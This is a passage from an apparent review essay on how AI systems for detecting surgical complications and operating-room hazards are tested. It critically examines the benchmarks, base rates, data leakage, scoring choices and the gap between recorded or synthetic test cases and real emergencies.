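The probability on the right comes from test data, so the limits on test accuracy described above all apply to it. A larger margin reduces this probability, but there may not be room for one near a nerve or an artery.

A monitor for gas embolism would have the same weakness. If it were designed to stop the surgical gas pump whenever exhaled carbon dioxide fell by a third and blood pressure dropped, engineers could prove that the pump always stops when both conditions hold. But the pump would probably have kept running for Kennedy and Zamper's patient, whose exhaled carbon dioxide was 39.

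The proof's assumptions should cover sensor failures. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), traditional safety engineering starts from a model of the environment that includes the sensors, how they fail and how often. For the cuff gauge, the list of failures would have had to include a side tube melted shut by a hot light. The qualification problem applies to such lists as much as to rules. Checking a second signal, the usual remedy for artefacts, also gives some protection against sensor failures because nobody has to foresee the exact fault. In the spinal operation, the ventilator's volume reading showed that air was escaping, even though the cuff gauge reading was normal.

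## Tests on recorded operations

In surgery, the labelled cases for testing a system mostly come from video recorded by an endoscope, microscope or ceiling camera, or from the logs of monitors and other devices. People label each recording, for instance with the current step of the operation or the moment bleeding starts. Developers then fit a model to some of the operations and test it on the rest.

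Small choices in this procedure can change the score considerably. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if frames from one operation end up in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by memorising that operation. Careful developers therefore put all the frames from an operation in the same set. The score also depends on how much of the recording the model receives. During surgery a system has only the video up to the present moment, but a test on a finished recording can include what came later. *State-of-the-art of situation recognition systems for intraoperative procedures* (Junger, Frommer and Burgert, 2022) cites a system for gallbladder removal that recognised the stage of the operation with 92.0% accuracy when it had the whole video and 81.7% when it had only the video up to that moment.

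### Events from tags and monitor signals

Knowledge-based event detection uses written rules for how small events combine into larger ones. In *A Pervasive Computing System for the Operating Room of the Future*, Agarwal, Joshi and colleagues describe a prototype from the mid-2000s. Staff, drugs and supplies carry radio tags, and a reader checks for them every two seconds. Single readings are unreliable, so the software counts a tag as present only after five detections within 30 seconds, and as absent after 120 seconds without one.

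The software also uses fuzzy sets to translate the patient monitor's numbers into descriptions such as "low and decreasing". Fuzzy sets allow a blood pressure to be partly low and partly normal, instead of switching from one to the other at a fixed limit. Finally, 27 rules combine the descriptions with the tags and with earlier events. If breathing rate and blood pressure drop abruptly, the heart rate stays stable and the reader has detected an anaesthetic drug, the system records the start of anaesthesia. Another rule applies after a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. If low blood pressure then starts to rise and a fast pulse starts to slow, the rule indicates that someone has let the air out.

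Agarwal and colleagues tested the prototype on data from a patient simulator, a mannequin whose computer generates vital signs. They ran one scenario, a battlefield injury, with five patient profiles. It included heavy blood loss, a tension pneumothorax, its release and an infusion of fluids. The system detected most kinds of event more than 90% of the time and got them in the right order, with delays of a few seconds to 56 seconds. It did worse on blood loss and fluid infusion, for which it lacked some of the relevant measurements. Blood loss and a tension pneumothorax both raise the heart rate and lower the blood pressure, so the rules had to use the patient's history to tell them apart.

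These are good results for so few rules, but the test was easy. The vital signs came from a simulator, whose program probably resembles the textbook knowledge behind the rules more closely than a real patient does. A more basic weakness is that the tags show only that a drug is in the room, not that anyone has given it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ with real patients and that adding rules for more events may increase false positives.

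### Recognising the stage of an operation

Most later work has used video and learned models, usually to recognise the stage of the operation. Junger and colleagues reviewed 58 papers from 2010 to early 2020 and compared 52 of them directly. The task was to recognise broad phases in 38 of the 52, smaller steps in ten, and individual activities, such as cutting with a particular instrument, in four.

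Accuracy across the 52 systems ranged from 64.5% to 96%. Thirty-nine scored above 80%, but only 18 reached 90%, so the high figures people often quote for this field apply to about a third of the systems. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the reviewers generally took the best result from each paper. Only 24 systems were described as able to run during an operation, and none had a live test in an operating room. Gallbladder removal and cataract surgery, both highly standardised, accounted for 32 of the systems.

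The review also has evidence about where the errors come from. Its highest score, 96%, belonged to a rule-based system whose input was a list of surgical activities annotated by hand. Several developers tested the same system with both automatic and hand-made input. In one cataract system, replacing the video with hand-made labels of the instruments in use raised accuracy from 82.8% to 98.6%. In a gallbladder system, adding such labels to the video raised it from 68.1% to 88.9%. Another cataract system, already at 95.6%, gained almost nothing. In many of these systems, working out the stage was fairly easy once the instruments were known, and perception was the weak part. Adding better rules to a poor instrument detector would therefore probably not help much.

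Recognising phases is also different from recognising unexpected events. A phase recogniser assigns every moment to one of the planned phases. If an artery tears during dissection, "dissection" is still the correct label, and the system is scored as correct. A high score is therefore no evidence that the system would notice the bleed. Junger and colleagues add that recognition has so far not succeeded in more variable operations, where the order of steps is hard to define in advance. It is also hardest to say what counts as a departure from the plan in those operations.

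### Detecting complications

Detectors built for complications have had much less testing. Eppler, Sayegh and colleagues (2023) screened 2,313 papers for *Automated Capture of Intraoperative Adverse Events Using Artificial Intelligence* and found 13 that qualified. Seven dealt with bleeding, and others with damage to blood vessels, burns, poor blood supply to the bowel and abnormal electrical signals from muscles during thyroid surgery.

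Only four of the 13 papers had data that the reviewers could pool. From ten algorithms in those four papers, the reviewers calculated a sensitivity of 0.78 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.88) and a specificity of 0.81 (0.69 to 0.88). These averages combine results for eye surgery, bleeding, torn vessels and muscle signals, so they give a rough idea of the performance that developers were reporting but do not describe any particular detector. Major haemorrhage occurs in about 1 of 190 British cases. If a detector with this sensitivity and specificity classified each operation once, as involving major haemorrhage or not, about one in 47 of its alarms would be correct.

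The same detector would look far better on many test sets, because developers often collect extra examples of the event. In one of the studies that Eppler and colleagues reviewed, Morita and colleagues tested a detector of problems in cataract surgery on 100 videos, 50 of which contained a problem. This is sensible for measuring sensitivity, because a random sample would have contained too few problems. But when half the videos contain a problem, four out of five alarms from a detector with the pooled figures would be correct, instead of one in 47.

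The choice of score can hide the same difficulty. Wei and colleagues, also in the review, trained a model on 130 videos of keyhole surgery. For bleeding, its area under the ROC curve was 0.80. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen moment with bleeding a higher score than one without, and it does not depend on how common bleeding is. Average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across alarm thresholds, was only 0.36. For burns, the area under the curve was 0.93 and average precision was 0.56. Average precision is more useful to someone deciding whether to install an alarm.

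Eppler and colleagues used a standard checklist to assess the risk of bias. They rated the risk from patient selection as unclear in all 13 studies, so readers cannot tell whether the recordings were typical. Most studies did better on how they ran the detector and established the right answer. The samples were often very small. One study tested its bleeding detector on four videos, and the study of muscle signals had five patients. Another study's detector classified bleeding more accurately in a laboratory set-up than in real operations.

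External validation normally means testing on data from somewhere else, such as another hospital. The review misleadingly applies the term to seven studies because they divided their data into training and validation groups. Splitting one hospital's recordings cannot test what happens when the cameras, surgeons or patients change. The review's odds ratio of 14.7, which it describes as highly predictive, therefore applies mainly to the settings where the developers worked.

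### Moving to another dataset

Junger and colleagues found that few developers had tried their methods on more than one dataset. These are the examples they give:

| Method | First dataset | Another dataset | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Gallbladder, 92.4% | Gallbladder, 90.7% | 1.7 |
| Twinanda and colleagues | Gallbladder, 80.7% | Gallbladder, 79.5% | 1.2 |
| Lea and colleagues | Gallbladder, 84.6% | Gallbladder, 63.7% | 20.9 |
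| Bodenstedt and colleagues | Gallbladder, 74.5% | Bowel, 67.2% | 7.3 |
| Quellec and colleagues | Retinal membrane, 87.0% | Cataract, 72.9% | 14.1 |
| Katić and colleagues | Gallbladder, 96% | Pancreas, 90%; adrenal gland, 83% | 6 and 13 |

Losses vary from almost nothing to 21 points, even within one type of operation. Part of the difference comes from the labels, since research groups define phases differently and some datasets have more phases. The table may also understate the losses, because it compares methods, which developers can retrain for each dataset. A hospital that buys a finished product gets a fixed model, which may lose more.

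In part of *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence*, Rau, Endo and colleagues (2025) examined fixed models. They ran 11 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 17 kinds of task from 13 surgical datasets. Most of the vision-language models had no special training in surgery. The researchers compared them with supervised models, each trained on labelled examples for one task.

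The general models did clearly worse than supervised models tested on the same dataset they had been trained on. For recognising instruments in one gallbladder dataset, the supervised model had an F1 score of 0.62, against 0.34 for GPT-4o. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in a number from 0 to 1, and is low if either is low.) Rau and colleagues then looked at four tasks for which a supervised model had been trained on one dataset and tested on another, and the gap was considerably smaller. In instrument recognition, the supervised model scored below GPT-4o, and general models given five labelled examples with the question beat it by up to 58%. With five examples, they also nearly matched the supervised model at recognising phases. The exception was locating anatomy, where the general models remained poor and examples did not help.

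The general models came out ahead largely because the supervised ones had got worse, and Rau and colleagues conclude that neither type is robust enough for real surgery. Some of the general models may also have had surgical images in their undisclosed training data, in which case the datasets were not entirely new to them. The comparison shows that a supervised model's score on its own dataset is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

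The task most relevant to unexpected events was recognising surgical errors. The models received a clip and chose which of four errors, such as bleeding or a burn, it showed. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of up to 0.52. But the task did not test whether the models could tell that an error had occurred, which a monitoring system would have to do. GPT-4o did badly at identifying when an error began and ended. The open model Qwen2-VL scored higher on this second task, but often gave the same answer regardless of the clip.

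### Can general models recognise the instruments?

The models Rau and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones are much better at describing ordinary images. Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, asked whether that improvement carries over to a very simple surgical task, naming the instruments in view. The study was a collaboration between the Surgical Data Science Collective, a non-profit that collects operation videos, and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

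The data were 67,634 frames from videos of 66 operations performed through the nose at the base of the skull. Ten surgeons at seven institutions had donated the videos. Three annotators without clinical experience marked which of 31 instruments appeared in each frame, and reviewers found that fewer than 10% of the frames needed correction, so the task is not hard for people. A model got credit for a frame only if it listed every instrument in it and no others. Always giving the most common set of instruments would be right in 13.4% of the test frames.

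Without further training, nineteen open-weight models, released between September 2023 and September 2025, did little or no better than that. The best was Qwen3-VL-235B, with 14.5%. Gemma 3 27B rose from 9.8% to 51.1% after the researchers trained it for the task on frames from 53 of the operations. YOLOv12-m, a specialised detector about a thousandth of Gemma's size, reached 54.7%.

The most informative experiment varied how many of Gemma's parameters training could adjust, from 4.7 million to 2.4 billion. Accuracy on the 53 training operations rose to 98.6%, but accuracy on the 13 held-out operations stayed below 40%, because the model had largely memorised the training operations. If the researchers had mixed frames from all 66 operations before splitting them into training and test sets, test accuracy could easily have been close to 98.6%.

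Skobelev and colleagues repeated the work on a public set of 50 gallbladder removals and added five proprietary models. Both trained models again beat all the untrained ones. The researchers argue that progress is limited more by a lack of specialised data than by model size. This is plausible, but the experiment enlarged only the trainable part of the model, so it doesn't show how much data from more operations would raise the score. The university's account, Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, goes further and claims that massive amounts of general data weaken a model's ability to recognise surgical tools. The paper's results don't support this. Larger general models tended to do slightly better than smaller ones, though all of them scored far below the trained models.

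The strict scoring also calls for some caution, because a model that reliably found the important instrument but often added a second one would score near zero, although it might be useful. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (Poudel and Simon, 2026) reports a more favourable result from comparing Qwen2.5 with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description. Qwen2.5 was better without training and about equal after both had been trained. However, Grounding DINO is also a general model, so a specialised detector could still beat both.

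### Questions about the whole room

An endoscope shows only the inside of the patient, but many hazards, such as a break in sterility, occur elsewhere in the room. Özsoy, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized Foundation Models for Intelligent Operating Rooms*, built the ORQA benchmark from four datasets recorded mostly outside the body, by room cameras or cameras worn by surgeons. Its 23 types of question include how many people are present, what a surgical robot's next step will be and whether a sterility breach is taking place. The test contains 10,000 questions, each scored from 0 to 1.

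| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORQA (trained on these datasets) | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.215 |
| Always giving the most frequent answer | 0.191 |
| GPT-4o | 0.180 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.174 |

Özsoy and colleagues point out that language models can often explain what a sterility breach is but have difficulty extracting the relevant facts from the images. Junger and colleagues found the same pattern in much older systems, whose reasoning worked well once people supplied the right observations.

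The specialised model, also named ORQA, had a large advantage because it had trained on a million questions from the same four datasets. To see how much of its skill would transfer, the researchers left out one dataset at a time and tested the model on it. The specialised model still beat the general model they had built it from, but it performed only moderately without any training on the new dataset. Some of the loss may be trivial, as each dataset has its own names for things. A short period of additional training recovered part of the lost performance. A hospital would therefore need to collect and label some of its own recordings before relying on the system.

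The average over 23 tasks is also a poor measure of safety, because a model can raise its average by counting people correctly and still miss every sterility breach.

### Do the models use the video?

A model may also answer correctly without using the image. A language model asked what a surgeon is doing to the gallbladder with a hook can guess "dissecting" from general knowledge. In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such questions. Most of the team works for Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot.

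The researchers started with teaching videos in which surgeons explain what they are doing. Language models turned the explanations into questions, most of them multiple-choice, and wrote wrong options in the same style as the right one. Other models tried to answer without the video, and the researchers discarded every question that these models consistently got right. For the final test, they also replaced wrong options until a model trained to guess could no longer find the answer. Six surgeons checked the remaining questions, which left 340 on 69 types of operation.

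| | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 64.9% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 31.8% |
| SUREON-VLM (trained on similar questions) | 48.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 35.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.1% | 27.8% |
| Random guessing | 14.6% | 14.6% |

The differences among the top three models are not statistically significant, but the surgeons beat all of them. Even after all the filtering, Gemini got twice as many answers right without any frames as would be expected by chance. Guessing probably raised models' scores a good deal on earlier surgical benchmarks, most of which had no such filter. In *SurgXBench*, Cheng and Zhao (2026) examined which parts of an image influenced the answer and found that even models trained on surgery often relied on weak contextual cues instead of clinically meaningful evidence. Such a model could do well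 on routine operations, where the context usually points to the right answer, and fail when something unusual makes the context misleading.

Results by question type match the three levels of situation awareness fairly well. The video raised Gemini's score by 45 points on questions that asked it to describe an action, but made no difference on questions about why the surgeon was doing something. Predicting the next step was among the hardest tasks for the models, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 12.9% on it, slightly below chance. These figures are rough because each type had only about 30 to 40 questions, but the models were clearly better at perception than at comprehension or projection.

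On the older task of naming the phase of a gallbladder removal from single frames, SUREON-VLM had an average F1 score of 0.55, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.47, and GPT-5.1 had 0.36. SUREON-VLM's score rose to 0.79 when it received short clips. Developers have since released stronger general models than any of these, so all the scores should be read with their dates in mind. Comparing scores with and without video will remain useful, because a better language model can raise its score by guessing better.

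### What a recording leaves out

A benchmark can be large and still contain almost no emergencies. Take a dataset of 80 operations, a typical size for phase recognition. At the average British rate of major haemorrhage, there is about a two-in-three chance that it contains none. For rarer events the numbers are hopeless. And when a dataset does contain a few, even a perfect score on them means little. If a detector finds all *n* recorded events, the lowest true sensitivity compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

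$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector catches all of ten events, we can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 74%. To show a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence, it would have to catch 299 events without missing one. At the British rate of haemorrhage, that would take roughly 57,000 recorded operations.

Recordings of things going wrong may be even scarcer than the events themselves. According to Chicago Booth's account, surgeons are reluctant to show imperfect work, especially for training widely used software. The teaching videos used as the source for SUREON are also likely to show operations that a surgeon was willing to present to an audience. A model trained and tested on such material has little exposure to the cases in which it would be needed.

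The labels are also biased by hindsight, because annotators can watch the whole recording. An annotator who has seen a vessel bleed can go back and mark the first faint trace of blood as the start. During the operation, that trace might have looked the same as dozens of others that led to nothing serious. A model that misses it is penalised, even if nothing visible at that point set it apart. In SUREON, the correct answer comes from the surgeon who narrated the video, who knew the patient, the plan and the outcome. Other surgeons who watched only the clip agreed with the narrator's explanation for an action in just 35.1% of cases. Some of the disagreement reflects specialised knowledge, but some questions probably can't be answered from the clip.

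Recordings can also make a detector look better than it is, because they include the team's reaction. Once the surgeon has noticed a bleed, suction and a clamp soon appear in the picture. A model can learn to recognise these tools, and a test that scores the whole bleeding episode will count this as success even though the alarm comes after the surgeon has noticed the bleed. Testers can correct for this by measuring when the alarm occurs relative to the human response. Morita and colleagues did something close to this in the cataract study, where the system detected the problem before an ophthalmologist in 42 of 44 cases.

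When a system raises an early alarm on a recording, the surgeon in the video never hears it, so the test cannot show whether the warning would have prevented the injury, come too late to matter or distracted the surgeon at a bad moment. It also cannot show how much false alarms would interrupt the operation. If surgeons came to rely on the warnings, they might operate differently, for example by proceeding faster until an alarm sounded. The system would then be working on operations unlike the ones in its test set.

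## Tests with written emergencies and staged hazards

Recordings contain few emergencies, and researchers can't repeat a real one to see whether a second system would have done better. They therefore construct emergencies by writing a patient's story, generating vital signs or adding a hazard to a photograph. This lets them give every system the same event, know the right answer in advance, and change one detail to see whether the system's answer changes.

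The drawback of constructed cases is that the researcher decides what goes into them. A researcher who writes "carbon dioxide is climbing and the jaw is rigid" has already picked the two findings that matter out of everything happening in the room. A written case therefore tests comprehension and projection but hardly tests perception. The researcher also chooses how many cases of each kind to include and how hard to make them, so a 30% failure rate on constructed cases doesn't mean the system would fail in 30% of real emergencies.

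### Seven crises from an emergency manual

*Summary of "Benchmarking Large Language Model Performance in Perioperative Crisis Responses"* (Cohen, 2026) describes how Hurley and colleagues gave 22 language models written cases based on seven scenarios from the Stanford Emergency Manual, a book of crisis protocols for operating rooms. Three of the scenarios are heart problems: asystole, in which the heart's electrical activity stops; pulseless ventricular tachycardia, in which the heart beats too fast to pump blood; and a dangerously slow heartbeat. The others are anaphylaxis, a fire in the airway, malignant hyperthermia and local anaesthetic systemic toxicity, in which a numbing drug enters the bloodstream and poisons the heart and brain.

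Each model had to answer as an anaesthesiologist would, by naming the emergency, giving the time-critical steps and adding actions to prepare for what would probably happen next. Three of the researchers graded the answers with a separate rubric for each scenario, and their grades agreed closely. They deducted points for harmful advice. Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine, and without the penalty a model could have scored well by listing every treatment in its training data.

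OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest across the scenarios and Meta's Llama 3.2 lowest. Small models did badly, although size alone did not always predict the result. Models with extra medical training did worse than the larger models they were based on, so a "medical" model is not necessarily the safer choice for a hospital.

The models did best on asystole and pulseless ventricular tachycardia and less well on airway fire and local anaesthetic toxicity. In general, they handled crises that can happen anywhere better than crises specific to anaesthesia, probably because many courses and textbooks cover cardiac arrest protocols, whereas few people outside anaesthesia write about anaesthetic toxicity. Using the common protocol can be dangerous when a local anaesthetic causes the cardiac arrest, because guidelines then recommend much smaller doses of adrenaline than usual, together with an infusion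 of fat emulsion. A model that recited the ordinary protocol would sound competent but omit the fat emulsion, which is the most important treatment.

Anaesthetists rarely see any of the seven crises, but the protocols are in print, so the crises are not very novel for a language model. Hurley's test therefore measures recall much more than response to novelty. Once somebody had identified the emergency, a rule-based system that displayed the right page of the manual would earn nearly full marks. Low scores on such a test are more informative than high ones, because a model that gives harmful advice in a crisis with a printed protocol can hardly be trusted in a crisis without one. Since o1-preview dates from 2024, the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

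A written case of this kind also presents all the information at once, while real emergencies unfold over time. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a study that comes a little closer to this. It covers 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 standard cases, with separate scores for listing possible causes, choosing tests, making the final diagnosis and managing the patient. Separate scores are useful because a model can be good at naming the disease once all the results are in but poor at listing possible causes earlier, when the team most needs that list.

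### Familiar questions with one detail changed

One way to tell recall from reasoning is to alter a familiar problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, Bedi and colleagues did this with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, by replacing each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that the new option was the only correct one, which left 68 questions. Bedi explains in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* that models had struggled with decision-support tasks in the group's earlier work. The researchers suspected that matching patterns was not enough for those tasks.

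PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, all of which are now old. The press summary in Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that the change made the models much less accurate, with DeepSeek getting six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. DeepSeek's six errors are a milder failure than the headline suggests.

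The change matters for unexpected events because it tests whether a model can reject every option on the list, as the carbon dioxide classifier would have needed to do when the side tube burned. Still, some of the errors may come from the exam format. Multiple-choice questions usually ask for the best option available, and a model with a lot of practice at them will tend to pick the least bad one. A clinician who asks an open question doesn't make the model choose from a list.

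In *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 new questions, called mARC-QA. The questions exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar feature of a problem triggers a habitual solution and blocks a better one. For example, a lethargic patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, normally makes doctors think of bleeding in the brain. In one question, the patient has an invented syndrome and was born with no brain, so the bleed is impossible and the right answer is to obtain more history. GPT-4o chose to reverse the warfarin, citing a possible brain haemorrhage. In another question, a man who has lived his whole life on a space station appears to be asleep, with a slow pulse and low blood pressure. The right answer was to try waking him, but GPT-4o recommended a powerful drug to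 raise his blood pressure.

Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, and several others scored near or below the 20% expected from guessing. The models were also overconfident. The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. Even the best models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, so asking a model twice is a poor check on its answer.

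This looked like good evidence for a basic limit of the kind Cummings describes. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) drew that conclusion from a different set of clinical tasks. It found that models had the relevant medical knowledge but repeatedly failed to apply it, and it attributed this to a flaw in their architecture that greater scale alone would not fix.

A rerun of mARC-QA makes a fixed limit less plausible. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, tested newer models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' average. The study could have detected only a large difference, because it included just five physicians, whose average could plausibly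 lie between 55% and 75%. Still, a rise from 50% to 75% in about a year is large.

Shidara and colleagues also examined the 20 questions that most of the physicians had answered wrongly. The physicians averaged 36% on them, while Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 11, reliably wrong on five and inconsistent on four. The researchers took this as a sign that the models may be less prone to fixation than people. I don't think the comparison alone supports that.

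The 20 questions were selected because the physicians had missed them, which guaranteed a low physician score. Selecting the questions that Claude missed would likewise bias the comparison toward the physicians.

Two other facts make the scores hard to interpret. The questions have been public since February 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them. At least one official answer is also open to dispute. The question describes a child with two broken legs and a blood pressure of 55/30, measured on an arm that surgeons had amputated below the elbow. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues treat the reading as untrustworthy, but a cuff goes on the upper arm, which this child still has, so the reading could be real and the child could be in shock. Physicians may therefore have lost some points because they reasonably disagreed with the answer key.

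*MedEinst* (2026), another test built on the Einstellung effect, sorts the errors of newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B, into three types. In "blindness", the decisive finding never appears in the model's reasoning. In "underthinking", the finding appears, but the model settles on the most likely diagnosis without testing it. In "overthinking", which occurred in advanced models such as GPT-5, the model invents a mechanism to make the contradictory finding fit the wrong diagnosis. Overthinking may be the hardest error for a clinician to catch, because the answer offers an explanation for all the evidence.

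All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published rerun of mARC-QA on models released in 2026. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can find the decisive clue itself, because the question always supplies it. The anaesthetists in the spinal operation had no written description stating that a light had melted the side tube.

### Synthetic patients who deteriorate

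Researchers can make up vital signs for test cases as well as stories. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care measurements to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The models included logistic regression, decision-tree methods and several neural networks. The two sets of training data had 21,139 and 30,681 cases, of which 13.2% and 11.5% ended in death. Any one kind of deterioration is much rarer than that, and developers normally hold back only 10% to 15% of the data for testing, so an ordinary test set may contain very few examples of it.

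With guidance from doctors, the researchers generated synthetic patients whose measurements were far outside the normal range or rapidly getting worse. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these cases. TechTarget reports that they raised no alert for a very low breathing rate or low blood sugar, overestimated the risk from moderate injuries and underestimated the risk from severe ones. The researchers found similar faults in models that predict five-year survival from breast and lung cancer. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) describes a need for "test patients" in addition to real patient data.

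One possible explanation is that the models learned which patients die under normal care. When a patient's blood sugar drops, a nurse usually notices and gives glucose, and the patient survives. Low blood sugar may therefore look fairly harmless in the records. A model trained on such data could predict deaths accurately and still be a terrible alarm, because staff usually treated the dangers it needs to detect. The study was not designed to show whether this happened or the models simply failed to learn.

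Results from synthetic patients also need some caution. If a researcher pushes one measurement to an extreme and leaves the rest normal, the patient may be one who could not exist, and nobody knows the true risk of death for such a patient. But this does little to excuse missing an extreme breathing rate, because an ordinary threshold alarm would have caught it.

### Hazards painted into operating-room images

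Tests that use written questions and vital signs do not cover vision. In *OR-VSKC*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) constructed visual hazards to study what they call a visual-semantic knowledge conflict, in which a model can see an object and can state that it is forbidden, yet does not report it when asked whether the room is safe.

They began with safety standards, including protocols from the World Health Organization. Then they asked several language models which objects a person would easily recognise as out of place but a model might overlook. A panel of experts kept an object only if it broke a plausible safety rule, was clearly visible and was likely to expose such a blind spot. The final 18 kinds of object fall into three groups:

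- common mistakes, such as a mobile phone, coffee or bread
- occasional mistakes, such as an insect, a cat or burning candles
- unreasonable objects, such as a teddy bear, a balloon, a chef or a "No Parking" sign

An image generator painted the objects into frames from two existing collections of operating-room images. Each painted area had to cover more than 5% of the picture, so that a model could not miss the object merely because it was small. The generator produced over 150,000 images for the main collection, many of them poor. Four other models then checked each image for the intended object, and the researchers kept the image only if at least three found it. This left 26,992 images in the main collection and 1,198 in the second. Four clinical experts and two AI experts also made 713 images by hand and with AI tools, and kept only those that at least four of the six approved.

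The researchers use three queries. They test seeing by asking whether the image contains the object, such as a coffee cup. They test knowing by asking, in text alone, whether that object is a hazard in an operating room. They test reporting by showing the image and asking the general question, "Are there any unsafe or unreasonable factors?" A conflict exists when the model passes the first two tests and fails the third.

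The published accuracies are for reporting only. These are the results on the experts' images:

| Model | Main collection (509 images) | Second collection (204 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | not tested | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | not tested |
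| Llama 3.2 11B | 69.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before fine-tuning | 65.4% | 30.9% |
| BaichuanMed-OCR-7B (medical) | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 33.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | not tested | 31.6% |

Newer and larger models did much better, and the best general ones missed about one hazard in ten. The small models were inconsistent. When the rooms changed, GLM-4.6V-Flash went from worst to fairly good, while Llama and the untrained Qwen lost more than half their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that painted objects may stand out more in the second collection, but that would not explain why other models got worse there. A hospital that tested one of these models in a single operating room would learn little about how it would perform in another.

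None of these figures estimates how often a model would miss a hazard in practice. The researchers chose objects they expected models to overlook, which raises the failure rate, but they also made the objects large and conspicuous, which lowers it. The tests omit subtler breaches, such as a glove brushing an unsterile surface or a step done in the wrong order, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge are harder.

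The scoring raises further doubts. The general question ends with an instruction to answer briefly, so a model that mentioned only a real trailing cable would fail if the target was a coffee cup. The answer key also counts every foreign object as a violation. GPT-5.2 did worst on the unreasonable objects, at 81.5%, which Zhao and colleagues see as a lapse of common sense. But children often bring a soft toy to surgery, so a model may be right not to call a teddy bear unsafe. Each model also judged from the text of its own answer whether it had reported the hazard, so differences in judging could explain some of the differences between models' results.

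Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised Qwen's accuracy on the main synthetic images from 64.0% to 97.6%. It also worked for camera angles that the researchers had left out of training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that training activated it. Another possible explanation is that the model learned a list of 18 objects to look for. Testing it on a kind of object that was never in the training data, such as a garden hose, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The 97.6% accuracy is therefore evidence only about the kinds of hazards the model was trained on.

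The paper also gives no false-alarm rate on clean images. Every training image contained a hazard, so the model may have learned to always report one. A model that listed all 18 objects in every answer would score 100%. Hazards such as a cat are rare in real operating rooms, so if the trained model raised a false alarm in even 1% of clean images, nearly all its alarms would be false.

### Do explicit rules help?

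If a model detects the coffee cup but doesn't report it, the obvious remedy is to ask about coffee cups. OR-VSKC provides some evidence that focused questions work better than general ones, although no table compares the two directly. The researchers kept an image only when at least three of the four screening models answered yes to the focused question. Three of those models, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and GLM-4.6V, also took the main test. At least two of these three must have recognised the object in every image kept, so their average recognition rate was at least 67%. With the general question, they reported the hazard in an average of 53% of the main synthetic images, which is at least 14 percentage points lower, and the gap may be much larger.

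Zhao and colleagues also covered parts of three images and measured how much the model's confidence fell. When the question named the object, the untrained model's answer depended mainly on the part of the image that contained it, but when the question was general, the answer depended on scattered areas of floor and drapes. These results fit their account but only illustrate it, since they come from three images with coffee and a phone.

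A model that says yes to every focused question would look just as good on this evidence, because every image contained the object in the question. Focused questions also add up. Suppose a system asks about all 18 objects and each question has a false-positive rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean image is

$$1 - 0.99^{18} \approx 0.17$$

or about one image in six. And the nineteenth kind of object gets no question at all.

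A more elaborate approach turns each rule into a small program. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach outside medicine, to food hygiene, construction safety, social-media content and advertising. Its system, Guarden, uses a language model to break a written rule into simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". A surgical version might turn "no drinks near the sterile field" into "there is a drink" and "the drink is next to the drapes". Vision models check each statement separately and the program combines the results, so the general model doesn't have to classify the whole scene as safe or unsafe.

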